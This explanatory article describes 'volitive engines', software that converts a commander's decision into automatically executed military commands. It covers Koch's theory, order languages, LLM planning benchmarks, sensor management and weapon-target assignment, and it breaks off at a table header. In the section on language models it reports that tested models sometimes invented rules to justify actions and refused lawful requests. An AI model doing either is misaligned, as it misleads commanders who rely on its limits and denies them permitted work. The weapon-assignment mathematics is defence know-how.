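# Volitive Engines: Turning Commanders' Decisions into Automatically Executed Military Commands

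## What is a volitive engine, and where does the idea come from?

A volitive engine is software that turns a military commander's overall decision into a chain of commands, which machines then carry out without separate approval for each step. Suppose a commander decides, perhaps in a single spoken sentence, to defend the airspace over a harbour. Radars and launchers cannot act on that decision directly, so the software converts it into specific commands. It orders one radar to sweep the seaward side more often and another to stay silent to avoid revealing its position. It sends two drones to cover a valley that the radars cannot see into. When an approaching aircraft meets the conditions for an attack, the software assigns it to a launcher, sends the command to fire, and then turns a sensor towards the spot to check whether the missile hit.

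"Volitive" means "relating to the will", and a volitive engine turns a commander's decisions into military commands that are executed automatically. Air defence systems have worked in roughly this way for decades, but the use of the word for machines comes largely from Wolfgang Koch, a physicist and the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for defence technology.

### Koch's definition

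In an essay for the International Society of Information Fusion, Koch (2024) defines volitive engines as machines that "transform overall decisions of deliberate and responsible human volition" into chains of commands that machines execute automatically. Some commands gather data, for example by changing a radar's sweep. Others control subsystems, for example a drone's flight or the radio link to it. The rest achieve "effects on objects of interest". The military calls anything that produces such an effect, such as a missile or a jammer, an effector. In the controversial cases, the objects of interest are targets.

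Commanders and their staff make the overall decision, but how broad it has to be is less clear. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, notes that people decide at different levels of abstraction and detail, so "overall" has no fixed size. A pilot who picks out one hostile aircraft and orders an attack on it has taken an overall decision, relative to the guidance commands that follow. So has the commander who orders the defence of the harbour without naming any aircraft. The definition covers both people, but in the commander's case the software determines far more, including which aircraft to attack, which launcher to use and when to fire. Much of the disagreement about human control comes from the vagueness of "overall".

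The definition also puts sensing and shooting in the same chain without distinguishing them, although a mistaken firing order may kill the crew of an airliner, while a mistaken radar order wastes only a little radar time. It describes the input as "deliberate and responsible", but the software would presumably convert a hurried or thoughtless decision just as smoothly, so the phrase is best read as a requirement on the user.

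The rules of engagement set external limits on the chain. These orders define when, where and against whom soldiers may use force, but give no tactical instructions. According to Koch's 2020 paper *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, they set a legally binding framework for a particular mission, which may, for example, forbid anyone to engage a target before it is fully identified. Koch adds that engineers must take these rules into account right down to the design of the algorithms.

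### Two engines and one loop

Koch always introduces the volitive engine together with a counterpart, the cognitive engine. The cognitive engine fuses streams of data from sensors, human observers, the mission plan and background knowledge into a picture of the situation. A person uses this picture to make a decision, and the volitive engine carries it out.

Koch places both engines in what he calls the OODAA loop (observe, orient, decide, act, assess). The first four steps come from the American military thinker John Boyd, and the added "assess" step checks what the action achieved. The cognitive engine supports observing and orienting. A person makes at least the overall decision, and the volitive engine takes over at "act". Assessment needs both engines, because a sensor has to look at the result and the fusion software has to interpret the data. The loop then repeats, and Koch expects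 armed forces to run it at "machine speed".

Speed is also Koch's main reason for wanting the second engine. He argues that with both engines, commanders can still act on short timescales. With only the cognitive engine, a commander would understand the situation quickly but then lose time issuing every order in person to widely scattered, fast-moving drones, jets and ships.

The 2020 paper distinguishes cognitive assistance from automated action by the questions behind them. Cognitive assistance has to answer "what" questions about which objects are present, what they are, how they relate to each other and which of them pose a threat. Automated action depends on a "why", and Koch uses Aristotle's four causes to organize its design. The goal is the final cause, which engineers usually specify with performance parameters. The algorithm that pursues the goal is the efficient cause, the rules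 it follows are the formal cause, and the available means, with their particular properties, are the material cause. The scheme is brief and rather abstract, but it implies that someone must choose the parameters that represent a commander's purpose in the machine.

In practice the engines are less separate than the loop suggests, because the volitive engine also commands the sensors. If it has sent both drones to the valley, the cognitive engine has less data from the seaward side, and the commander makes the next decision with that gap in the picture. So a person who enters the loop only at "decide" works with information that already depends on how the previous decision was carried out. Koch lists managing data collection among the core tasks of these machines in his 2022 paper, but he doesn't draw this conclusion. He does insist that a situation picture must show its own limits and gaps,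 which would help a commander notice the neglected sector if the software registers it as neglected.

### Whose will it is

Koch (2019), in *FCAS*, compares machines such as volitive engines to mechanical tools. They increase our natural capacity to perceive and act, much as a tool increases the body's strength. In his view, only persons perceive intelligently and act autonomously, and a volitive engine does not will anything.

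He takes the philosophical argument for this from Aristotle, by way of the German philosopher Robert Spaemann. A natural thing carries its purpose within itself, whereas an artificial thing has a form and a material, but its "how" and "why" lie in the person who made it or uses it. Software is artificial, so any purpose in its operation is somebody's purpose. In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence"), Koch writes that the machine always remains a "something" for "somebody", an object and never a subject. Koch and Matter (2024), in *Who Decides What to Do?*, draw the moral conclusion that machines have no responsibility, since responsibility requires a capacity for freedom.

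Koch reserves autonomy for people. In his 2024 essay, he describes it as a person's right and capability to think independently and to bring about a freely set effect, but he adds that the chain of command sets that effect. The will that the engine extends may therefore belong to an organisation as much as to the individual at the console.

Koch's claim that a machine has no will concerns what kind of thing a machine is, and no trial of a weapon system could confirm or refute it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish how many choices the software makes after the commander states a decision and before a missile is fired. Koch accepts that a person may delegate "subordinate decisions" to a machine, but maintains that the act of delegating is always human and always somebody's responsibility. His claim is therefore compatible with a machine that selects every target.

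Koch writes that certain processes underlying perception and action are "excarnated". In a reversal of incarnation, they leave the human body and run on machines, which complete them much faster and on far more data. The conscious perceiving and the willing stay with the person. Koch was less careful about this distinction in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a 2024 interview in Ethics and Armed Forces with him and the retired German air force general Ansgar Rieks. There he said that people outsource perception, reason and decision-making to machines, and that machines can do only what people can do, but faster and on a larger scale.

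It would be unfair to read too much into a spoken remark, but if decision-making itself can move to the machine, the boundary between a will and its execution is harder to maintain than the essay implies. Speed also matters more than "only faster" suggests. A staff officer could in principle assign every launcher to an aircraft by hand and check every assignment the software makes. At the speed armed forces want from these engines, the officer can do neither, and can only make the initial decision and use whatever chance remains to interrupt.

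### From "technical autonomy" to "engines"

Koch described the idea before he used the word "volitive". In 2019 he still used "cognitive machines" for both functions and called the executing half "technical autonomy". It automated chains of effects (*Wirkungsketten* in German) and controlled sensors, platforms and effectors. The adjective "volitive" seems to appear first in the 2020 paper, which discusses how to design "volitive tools" responsibly. In that paper, automation translates decision makers' intentions into "complex cause-effect chains". *On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Information Fusion* (Koch 2021, submitted in March 2020) describes algorithms that turn "acts of will" into partially or fully automated command sequences.

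By 2022 Koch was calling the tools "volitive machines" and describing their input as an overall decision that someone has deliberately taken. *Verantwortbarkeit als technisches Designprinzip künstlich intelligenter Maschinen* (Koch, 2022), a German version for lawyers, uses the plain word *Befehlsketten* (command chains). The 2024 term "engines" means almost the same thing as "machines" did. Koch had long used the word in "fusion engines", the software that combines sensor data.

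Some of these changes are only in label, but the move from intentions to decisions is more substantial. An intention may be vague, so software that starts from one has to interpret it, whereas a decision is made by a particular person at a particular time. The move from effects to commands helps in a similar way, because an engineer can record commands and review them afterwards. Koch has also stopped using "autonomy" for what the machine does. In the 2024 interview he called it "an unfortunate term" and preferred to speak of partial or full automation.

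His claims about what exists have shifted as well. In the 2022 paper he wrote that volitive machines "will become key elements" of the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link crewed jets with drones. Two years later he described volitive engines as "in part already existing". He did not say in that essay which ones he meant, but in the interview of the same year he described how a frigate defends itself against missiles that fly just above the water. The crew sees these missiles very late, so the systems that evaluate the threat and assign the weapons run fully automatically. Koch added that the commander switches them on deliberately and will not do so when arriving in Kiel during the city's sailing festival. These systems are a good candidate because one human decision, to activate them, starts a chain that ends in weapon fire.

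The word has appeared less often recently. Koch's talk at the trade fair PMRExpo in November 2025 was titled "Accountability as a design principle for defence technology systems". In June 2026 he spoke to Jürgen Dickmann, of the automotive news service DVN, about "intelligent automation", controlling sensors and platforms to improve data collection, and supporting human decisions, but did not use "volitive". The omission probably means little, because he was talking to car engineers. The function he described is recognisably the same, though he now justified it by personnel shortages and the need to protect soldiers on a battlefield where the enemy can see nearly everything.

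Koch writes about this technology as one of its developers. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE's Institute Management* (2026) ranks FKIE among the organisation's largest institutes in defence research. Koch told Dickmann that it has grown from about 80 employees to more than 650, and named the arms and electronics companies Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz as its cooperation partners. According to the University of Bonn's *Professional Carrer* page on Koch, the institute is also the German defence ministry's main consultant in its field and works for the defence industry. In a short profile of FKIE, Koch calls it the leading scientific partner of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, on digitalisation. FKIE and Airbus even set up the panel that is to propose ethical and legal limits for the Future Combat Air System, as Shephard Media's *Airbus and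 Fraunhofer FKIE form panel on responsible tech use* reports. Koch's account is therefore good evidence of what the builders of such systems intend, but evidence of how the systems behave has to come from other sources.

### Between advice and autonomous weapons

The official German position, as the Bundeswehr (2026) presents it, is that people will keep making the important decisions and AI systems will support them. A decision support system fits this position easily because it only gives advice. *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) describes a prominent example, the American Maven Smart System, which began with image analysis in 2017. Officers can now use it to question very large operational databases in ordinary language and quickly receive proposed courses of action. Someone then has to choose one and make sure that units carry it out. A volitive engine starts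 working once that person has chosen.

The same product can nevertheless be both a support system and a volitive engine. Suppose each proposed course of action already contains the finished orders for every drone and launcher. Clicking "approve" then completes the advice and immediately starts the command chain, so the software changes from a support system into a volitive engine. Koch also blurs the distinction by describing both of his engines as "assistance".

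The concept of a volitive engine also differs from that of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as interviewers from Ethics and Armed Forces summarised its position for Koch and Rieks, defines an autonomous weapon as one that performs the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Many volitive engines fall outside this definition. For example, one that only steers radars and reconnaissance drones is not a weapon. Conversely, a munition that circles for hours and strikes whatever its seeker recognises may be an autonomous weapon even though it doesn't command a network of sensors and platforms.

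The frigate is both volitive and autonomous. It is volitive in Koch's sense because its commander's will starts the process, and it meets the Red Cross definition of autonomy because it then selects and engages incoming missiles by itself. Koch resisted the label "autonomous", arguing that nobody applies it to a coffee machine because it makes coffee without help. Rieks argued that only complete automation is autonomy, while 98 per cent is merely a high degree of automation. Since a human decision always enters somewhere, he concluded that there will never be an autonomous system in this sense. But Rieks counts the whole process, including the moment when someone switches the system on, while the Red Cross looks at what happens to each target. Almost nothing could qualify as autonomous under Rieks's definition, so it cannot be used to tell a closely supervised weapon from a loosely supervised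 one.

Another set of terms describes the person's role more directly. With a human in the loop, each critical action requires someone's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Under pre-authorisation, a person sets conditions in advance, and the system acts without further approval once they are met. The same software design can work under any of these arrangements, although requiring approval for every shot breaks the command chain into short pieces and loses some of the speed.

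Koch uses the term "human in the loop" differently. In his 2024 essay he accepts that combat decisions must sometimes be automatic, and he applies the term to the operator who can overrule them. By the usual definitions that operator is on the loop, because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. Koch considers the distinction secondary and prefers to ask whether some identifiable person bears responsibility, a view that has its critics. He told his interviewers that on the frigate this responsibility extends well beyond the commander, to the people who set the system's parameters during mission planning, programme development and research.

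## How is a commander's decision turned into orders a machine can carry out?

The commander of a frigate can start its missile defence with a switch, because engineers and planners have already settled nearly everything that follows. A decision in words needs more conversion. A battalion commander might give a unit of armed reconnaissance drones the order "Protect the convoy in this corridor from 06:00 to 10:00 and avoid escalation." The software has to extract the tasks, fix who does what, where, when and why, break each task into subtasks, add preconditions and limits, and send commands to particular drones and sensors. The times need almost no conversion. Somebody has to choose what protection consists of before the software can turn "protect" into commands, and "avoid escalation" will be lost unless somebody replaces it with something narrower.

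### The five-part order

Armies standardised their orders long ago, which gives the software a head start. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe the usual five parts:

- Situation: the enemy, friendly forces, and any units that join or leave.
- Mission: one statement of who, what, where, when and why. In their example, a battalion seizes an objective at 06:00 on a given date to prevent an enemy advance.
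- Execution: the commander's intent, the concept of the operation, the tasks for each subordinate unit and the coordination between them.
- Sustainment: fuel, ammunition, food, medical support and transport.
- Command and control (also "command and signal"): who commands, from where, and on which frequencies.

The convoy sentence is only a small part of such an order. The corridor's coordinates and the position of the nearest hostile unit belong in other parts, so software that has only the sentence lacks most of what it needs.

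Commander's intent differs in kind from the other parts of an order. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines it as a concise expression of the purpose and desired end state, which helps subordinates act without further orders "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". It should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who let his staff write the rest of his orders but drafted the intention himself and called it "the one overriding expression of will". Intent is the part of an order that best fits Koch's sense of "volitive", and it is also the hardest part to convert.

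A commander's statement of intent can be short because its readers share the commander's training, doctrine and experience. In 1864 the Union general Ulysses Grant told his subordinate William Sherman what work he wanted done, left the method to him and asked only to see his plan. John Boyd thought the secret of the German command system lay in what its officers left unstated, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and military leadership. Suppose the intent behind the convoy order is that a hospital gets its supplies today and a ceasefire holds. A lieutenant who knows this would rather have a truck damaged than a border guard killed. Conventional planning software lacks this background unless people enter it.

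### From the sentence to the fields

Staff officers begin with mission analysis. They separate the specified tasks, which the higher headquarters states, from the implied tasks, which the commander infers. In an example from Park and colleagues, securing an objective is a specified task and securing the route to it is an implied one. For the convoy, "protect" is the specified task. The implied tasks might include searching the corridor before the trucks enter, identifying vehicles that approach, and keeping one drone in the air while another recharges.

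Their example also has a row for constraints, which contains an obstacle, a river flowing across the area. But "avoid escalation" is a prohibition on one's own side, and it would have to share that row or move into the end state. The choice matters because a planner may treat a constraint as a fixed limit and an end state as a goal to approach. Park and colleagues want the highest precision at this stage because an error in the mission analysis makes flawed plans much more likely.

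The "five Ws" come next: who, what, where, when and why. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that these are still too ambiguous for a computer. "Where" can mean the place where the actor is or the place where the action happens. For example, a missile team might be on a hill two kilometres outside the corridor. If the corridor limits where the drones can fly, they are not allowed to go and look at the hill, but if it limits which threats count, the software ignores the missile team.

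"Who" also has to be answered twice. A type of unit with the right capabilities is enough for planning, but tasking requires a particular unit. The convoy sentence gives neither answer, and it has no "why".

| Words in the order | What the software can store | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| "Protect" | A task code such as "escort" | Which threats count, and which responses |
| "the convoy" | An identifier with a live position | Whether a truck that falls behind still belongs to it |
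| "in this corridor" | An area on the map | Whether it limits the drones, the threats or both |
| "from 06:00 to 10:00" | A start time and an end time | What happens if the convoy is late |
| "avoid escalation" | No field of its own, at best a few prohibitions | Which acts would escalate |
| (nothing) | Who: a unit | The choice of drone unit |
| (nothing) | Why: a link to another task | The hospital and the ceasefire |

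### Breaking the task down

How far the software must break down a task depends on who receives it. As Tolk and colleagues explain, a unit that can plan for itself needs only the name of the task, but a robot that can't may need every action given as a step it can execute directly. Hierarchical task planning, an old AI technique, produces these steps from a library of methods. Each method lists the subtasks that accomplish a larger task and the conditions under which the method applies. The planner replaces each task with its subtasks until only basic actions remain. Each basic action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects. If a precondition fails, the planner goes back and tries another method.

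Suppose the library holds two methods for "escort". One requires at least three drones and places one ahead of the convoy and one on each flank. The other has a single drone circle above the trucks. With four drones available, the planner selects the first method and splits "scout ahead" into taking off, flying to a point two kilometres in front of the lead truck, aiming the camera at the road and reporting vehicles. Taking off requires a charged battery. Its effect is that the drone is in the air, which is a precondition for the flight. If a battery lasts 90 minutes, four hours of cover take at least three flights per position, or at least nine for all three positions. The planner then has to check whether four drones can recharge fast enough to fly them.

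The technique's main advantage is that an engineer can inspect every step. But the planner can only use the methods in its library. If nobody has written a method in which the convoy halts and waits, no plan will include a halt, even though a sergeant would think of it at once. The people who write the library, perhaps years before the operation, therefore decide much of what the planner can do when it is given an order to "protect".

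### Limits, and things to avoid

The planner also needs rules for when an action may start and what it must never do. Some preconditions are simple, such as a place and a time. Others summarise a judgement, as in Tolk and colleagues' example of an attack that may begin once "the logistical situation is sufficient". Somebody has to turn this condition into quantities of fuel and ammunition before a machine can use it, and the right quantities depend on the terrain, the weather and the enemy.

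Machines also need prohibitions stated explicitly. Tolk and colleagues call these "negative tasks", such as an order not to cross a certain line. They also distinguish objectives that a force wants to accomplish from outcomes it wants to avoid. An order to march from A to B while avoiding area C combines the two, and so does the convoy order. But the escalation that the convoy must avoid can't be outlined on a map like area C. Whether a low flight past a border post escalates a conflict depends on how the guards interpret it.

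The staff can substitute conditions that software can check. They might forbid drones from flying within a kilometre of the border, jamming radios, or firing unless someone has fired on the convoy first. These rules are sensible, but they still allow a drone to hover for four hours just outside the limit, in full view of a nervous garrison, which could do more harm than one brief crossing.

Another approach gives escalation a numerical weight. Tolk and colleagues refer to earlier simulation work, with more than 70,000 runs, that combined both kinds of objective in a utility function, a formula that scores each option. A very simple one for the convoy would be U = p − λe, where p is the probability that the trucks arrive intact, e is an escalation score and λ (lambda) is the weight given to escalation. Suppose a warning shot raises p from 0.90 to 0.95 and e from 0 to 0.2. Firing then scores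 higher than not firing if 0.05 is greater than 0.2λ, that is, if λ is below 0.25. Whether the drone shoots therefore depends on the value of λ, which the commander has never mentioned. A strict prohibition on warning shots would avoid this trade-off, but it would apply even if the convoy were otherwise almost certain to be lost.

Even with a common vocabulary, two systems can calculate the same term differently. One might calculate "successful breakthrough" from the forces left in the objective area, and the other from the ratio of combat power at the end of the battle. Tolk and colleagues therefore want systems to exchange the formula along with the term, and they want soldiers to define the formula. Rules of engagement also serve as checks on the commands at this stage of the conversion, and someone must decide whether the sending or the receiving system supplies them.

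### A grammar for orders

The result has to reach the drones in a form that different computers interpret in the same way. This is the purpose of Battle Management Language (BML), a family of formal languages for orders and reports. Two researchers, Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb, extended the five Ws into a full grammar, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. A tasking sentence begins with a verb, which determines the slots that follow: who gives the task, who receives it, whom it affects, where, when and why. A label at the end allows other sentences to refer to it. The convoy order might look like this in simplified form:

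*escort | Battalion HQ | Drone Platoon 2 | Convoy 7 | along Corridor Amber | start 06:00 | end 10:00 | in order to enable Resupply 3 | label 12*

The sentence now has a slot for "why", but here the slot contains a pointer to another task. A computer can check that Resupply 3 exists and that nobody has cancelled it, but it can't work out from the pointer how much risk the resupply is worth. "Avoid escalation" does not fit into the sentence, so the staff would have to write separate prohibitions in its place.

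Koch's institute, FKIE, supplied an editor for the grammar when a NATO group connected Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems to simulations in a 2007 demonstration. FKIE was then part of a different research organisation.

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization later developed C2SIM to replace its version of BML. The core standard dates from 2020 and covers command systems, simulations and robotic systems, with an extension for land warfare, according to TNO's *C2SIM Server*, the documentation of a Dutch implementation. Orders, requests, reports and starting data all use one common format. A shared server reduces the engineering work because ten systems need only ten connections to it, whereas they need up to 45 to communicate directly. The staff can also rehearse the escort order by sending it to a simulator and watching virtual drones follow a virtual convoy, then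 correct the order and send it to the real drones.

Lower-level commands specify very small actions. MSCOE's *Simulation Control* documents a low-level version of BML for individual simulated units and platforms, in which one instruction requests a new altitude. For the convoy, a similar command would order drone 1 to climb to 300 metres. A supervisor who watches only these commands can see that the drone obeys them, but not whether they protect anyone.

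Tolk and colleagues stress that a shared language also cannot determine how each system carries out a task, because this depends on the rules built into the receiver. Given the same "escort" order, one make of drone might stay with a truck that breaks down while another follows the rest of the convoy. Tolk and colleagues propose a "decision matrix" that lists, for each activity and event, the task to perform next. In their example, a unit that is answering one call for fire receives another, and the next task in the matrix is to compare priorities. A matrix for the convoy could specify what a drone should do when a truck breaks down, but only if the people who wrote it had anticipated that event.

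### What language models add

All of this requires a person to put the order into fields first. Language models can take ordinary text instead, and Park and colleagues want to use one trained on operation orders. It would extract the purpose and the specified and implied tasks, which the system would combine with current information about terrain and the enemy. Further AI models would draft several courses of action, play each against the enemy's most likely plan, and rank them by criteria such as probability of success and expected damage. The commander would keep final authority.

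Park and colleagues present a design without test results. They state that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but they leave validation by simulation to future work. They also use "extract" both for finding tasks stated in the text and for identifying implied tasks. The text does not contain implied tasks, which by their own definition a commander identifies by judgement, so a model has to infer them.

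*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, makes this distinction in its grading. Its yes-or-no criteria cite American joint planning doctrine and separate extraction, synthesis and inference. In the convoy order, finding the start time would be extraction. Using the corridor's length and the trucks' speed to check whether four hours are enough would be synthesis. Concluding that the drones should stay away from the border post would be inference. The test gives no points for fluent prose and scores critical omissions separately. *MA-Bench* contrasts this grading with the evaluation of COA-GPT, an earlier system that drafts courses of action using excerpts from doctrine. Its developers judged the drafts by the outcomes of simulated battles, so a plan could score well even if it ignored a limit that the simulator doesn't count.

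*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested language models on scenarios drawn from military doctrine and sorted their errors by the steps of Boyd's loop. The models were more reliable at identifying facts, such as a stated constraint or a sign of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values, resolving ambiguities or judging proportionality. Some invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. *ARMOR 2025* concludes that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls.

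On this evidence, a model would probably get the corridor and the times right but be less reliable on "avoid escalation". An invented rule is more dangerous in a command chain than in a conversation because the planner would treat it as a real limit and arrange the flights around it.

Error rates are available for general, non-military planning problems. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that 58.3 per cent of the invalid plans that language models produced broke a constraint in the first action. For the drones, an equivalent mistake would be a plan that starts by moving a drone still on the ground. Even the invalid plans that kept to the constraints rarely made progress towards the goal.

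*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported execution failures of about 69 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini and 82 per cent for GPT-4o on classical planning problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke fewer rules but missed the goal more often. These models are long out of date, and the figures are a poor guide to how a model of late 2026 would perform. The difference between breaking rules and missing the goal still matters, because conventional software can easily catch only the first. It can compare each action with its preconditions and reject an impossible flight at once, but it can detect a plan that misses the purpose only if somebody has encoded the purpose correctly. It is therefore sensible to have a language model draft plans and a formal planner check them, but this doesn't solve the problem of encoding a purpose such as "avoid escalation".

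### The letter of the order and its purpose

Western armies train officers to depart from the letter of an order when its purpose demands it. In the U.S. Army's approach, called mission command, the commander sets the purpose and subordinates make their own decisions within it, because no plan covers every case and the person on the spot often understands the situation better. The idea comes from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), which expected leaders to adapt to what they saw even if this violated earlier instructions. Boyd, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom in how to realise it.

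Suppose a puncture delays the convoy, which is still three kilometres from the end of the corridor at 10:00, when the order says the escort ends. Any lieutenant would carry on, but the drones turn for home unless somebody has replaced the end time with "until arrival". A careful designer will foresee this case, but may not foresee an ambulance that approaches the trucks at high speed from behind, or a flooded road that forces them out of the corridor. Commanders don't list such exceptions because they expect a competent subordinate to recognise them, so the order contains no instructions for these cases that could be converted into machine commands.

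Human subordinates, however, often fail to act as their commander intended, so the machine should not be compared with an ideal lieutenant. Lawrence Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested how well American officers understood their commanders' intent. Four battalion commanders wrote orders for a defensive operation, and four company commanders under each of them used those orders to prepare their own. Shattuck then gave every company commander two surprises. In one, the enemy blocked the company's task, but the battalion's larger aim was still achievable. In the other, the company finished early and its commander had to choose what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases. Three of these matched by coincidence and three were quite different decisions, which leaves 11, or 34 per cent.

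The sample is small, but the failures are instructive. Some officers stuck to their assigned mission even though an event nearby endangered the larger aim, and a machine might do the same. In other cases, the two commanders defined a term such as "delay" differently. A formal order language can prevent such misunderstandings, as long as the definition is sent with the term.

Consistency is therefore one benefit, since the same entry produces the same commands at any hour, at least with a conventional planner. The conversion can also leave a record. An investigator can see that the end time was 10:00, who entered it and which command followed, whereas a lieutenant's reasons may survive only in memory. Software can also check for contradictions. If drone 1 has an escort task from 06:00 to 10:00 and a recharging task from 08:00 to 09:00, software can compare the times and find the conflict before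 take-off, while a tired officer with forty such tasks might well miss it.

U.S. Army doctrine accepts tighter control where many units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault, and looser control in a pursuit. Nine drone flights over one road look more like the air assault. Yet even in highly controlled operations, the manual calls for initiative when existing orders no longer make sense. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* goes further and criticises NATO's formula of centralised intent and decentralised execution because it encourages people to think that subordinates receive only the execution. On that reading, mission command would be an empty idea, since the rigid Russian system also delegates execution. By the article's standard, a volitive engine that works from fields is a fast form of detailed command. The article concedes that misunderstood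 intent is "first and foremost a human/human problem", and Shattuck's results support this.

Giving a language model the commander's intent and permission to depart from the fields might restore the missing freedom. The drones might then stay with the late convoy. But the commander would no longer know in advance which commands could follow from the order, the check for contradictions would cover only the original plan, and the model would have to resolve ambiguities under pressure, where *ARMOR 2025* found models weak. A more modest solution is for the software to pause and send headquarters a question when the plan no longer fits. At 10:00 the drones would keep circling and headquarters would receive the question. This takes some extra time, and it works only if somebody has programmed the software to treat a late convoy as a reason to ask.

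## How does the system choose which sensor and which weapon to use?

An escort order can specify the convoy, the corridor and the drone platoon but leave open which drone flies ahead, which one watches the hill and which radio link carries the video. Engineers call the part of the software that makes these choices resource management, because it allocates scarce equipment among competing tasks. Koch's 2022 paper lists four kinds of equipment: sensors, platforms such as drones, communication links and effectors. His 2020 paper uses "resources management" as another term for technical automation, which would make it the core of a volitive engine.

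The four kinds interact. A drone that flies to the valley takes its camera along and uses part of a radio link, and some interceptors are useless unless a radar can track the target until impact. Researchers have therefore begun to assign sensors and weapons jointly (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026, *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*), but the principles are easier to understand separately.

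### Pointing the sensors

A radar has to divide its limited time between tracking targets and searching for new ones. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a radar model in which the clarity of an echo grows in proportion to the time spent on a target and falls with the fourth power of its distance. A target twice as far away therefore needs 16 times as long for an equally clear measurement, which leaves less time for other targets or for searching.

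A common rule is to point the sensor where an observation should reduce uncertainty most. Hero and Kreucher (2008), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Sensor Management*, measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when only one answer is possible and highest when all answers are equally likely. For each possible action, the software subtracts the average entropy it expects after the measurement from the current entropy. It then picks the action with the largest difference.

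Suppose a radar has time to examine one of two contacts. Contact A has a 50 per cent probability of being hostile and contact B has a 10 per cent probability, and the radar classifies either correctly nine times out of ten. A has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. After either reading, the more likely answer would have a probability of 90 per cent, which corresponds to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. B starts at 0.47 bits. A reading of "harmless" would lower this to about 0.10, but a reading of "hostile" would raise it to 1 bit, because at these rates half of those readings are false alarms. On average 0.26 bits would remain, a gain of 0.21, so the radar examines A.

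The radar does not always examine the most doubtful contact. If heavy rain around A reduced the radar's accuracy there to 60 per cent, the information gain from examining A would drop to 0.03 bits, and the radar would examine B instead.

This calculation leaves out what the contacts could do. Hero and Kreucher regard that as an advantage, since the sensor software can collect information without using details of the mission and leave those to a later program. Many experiments support the approach, although Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues, in *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria*, consider its theoretical justification inconclusive. But if A is a slow boat leaving the harbour and B is flying towards a tanker, most officers would want to check B first. The software will do so here only if somebody gives information about B more than about 2.5 times the weight of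 information about A.

Several designs include such weights. Martin's *Risk-Based Sensor Resource Management for Field of View Constrained Sensors* penalizes misclassifying some kinds of target more than others. *Stochastic Control for Cognitive Radar* (Charlish, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), a chapter written partly at Koch's institute, describes functions that convert the quality of each radar task into a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The software then adds up the scores, usually with weights. In *Sensor management for surveillance and tracking*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, the operator selects which aspects of threat should steer the radar, such as how fast and how close a target might come to a protected asset. In simulations, this reduced uncertainty about threat levels more than rival methods did, though some of those tracked targets more accurately. The main difficulty,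 according to the thesis, is describing threat mathematically.

Training can also build a weight into a system. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to divide a radar's time. During training, the network loses points for tracking errors, weighted by each target's priority, and for each target it has not yet found, weighted by a coefficient β (beta) that sets the importance of searching relative to tracking. The priorities are among the network's inputs, so an operator could in principle change them during use, but β affects the network only through training. A commander who suddenly worries more about new arrivals than about known targets would probably need a differently trained network.

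The rule in the example also accounts for only the next measurement. If B is about to disappear behind a headland for two minutes, it may be better to examine B now and A afterwards. Planning such sequences exactly means considering every possible reading and every action that could follow it, which *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes as typically requiring a prohibitive amount of computation. Designers therefore use approximations. For example, *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) presents a method that plans ahead for several sensors at once and tries to minimise location errors, missed targets and false targets.

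### Assigning the weapons

Once the sensors have found the threats, the software has to distribute a limited number of weapons over them. This is the weapon-target assignment problem, and its standard form is:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i stands for a threat and j for a type of weapon.
- Vᵢ is the value at stake if threat i gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j stops threat i.
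- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type j that the software assigns to threat i. It has to be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock.
- Σ means adding over all threats, and Π means multiplying over all types of weapon.

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that a single weapon fails. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that every weapon sent against the threat fails, if the failures are independent. The whole expression is the expected loss, and the software searches for the x values that minimize it.

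Suppose one missile is approaching a frigate and another a supply ship. Three interceptors are available, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping either missile, and a missile that gets through destroys its ship. Somebody has valued the frigate at 10 and the supply ship at 4. If two interceptors defend the frigate and one defends the supply ship, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10. The table compares the four possible splits, first with these values and then with the supply ship worth only 0.8.

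| Interceptors (frigate–supply ship) | Expected loss, supply ship worth 4 | Expected loss, supply ship worth 0.8 | Chance of losing the supply ship |
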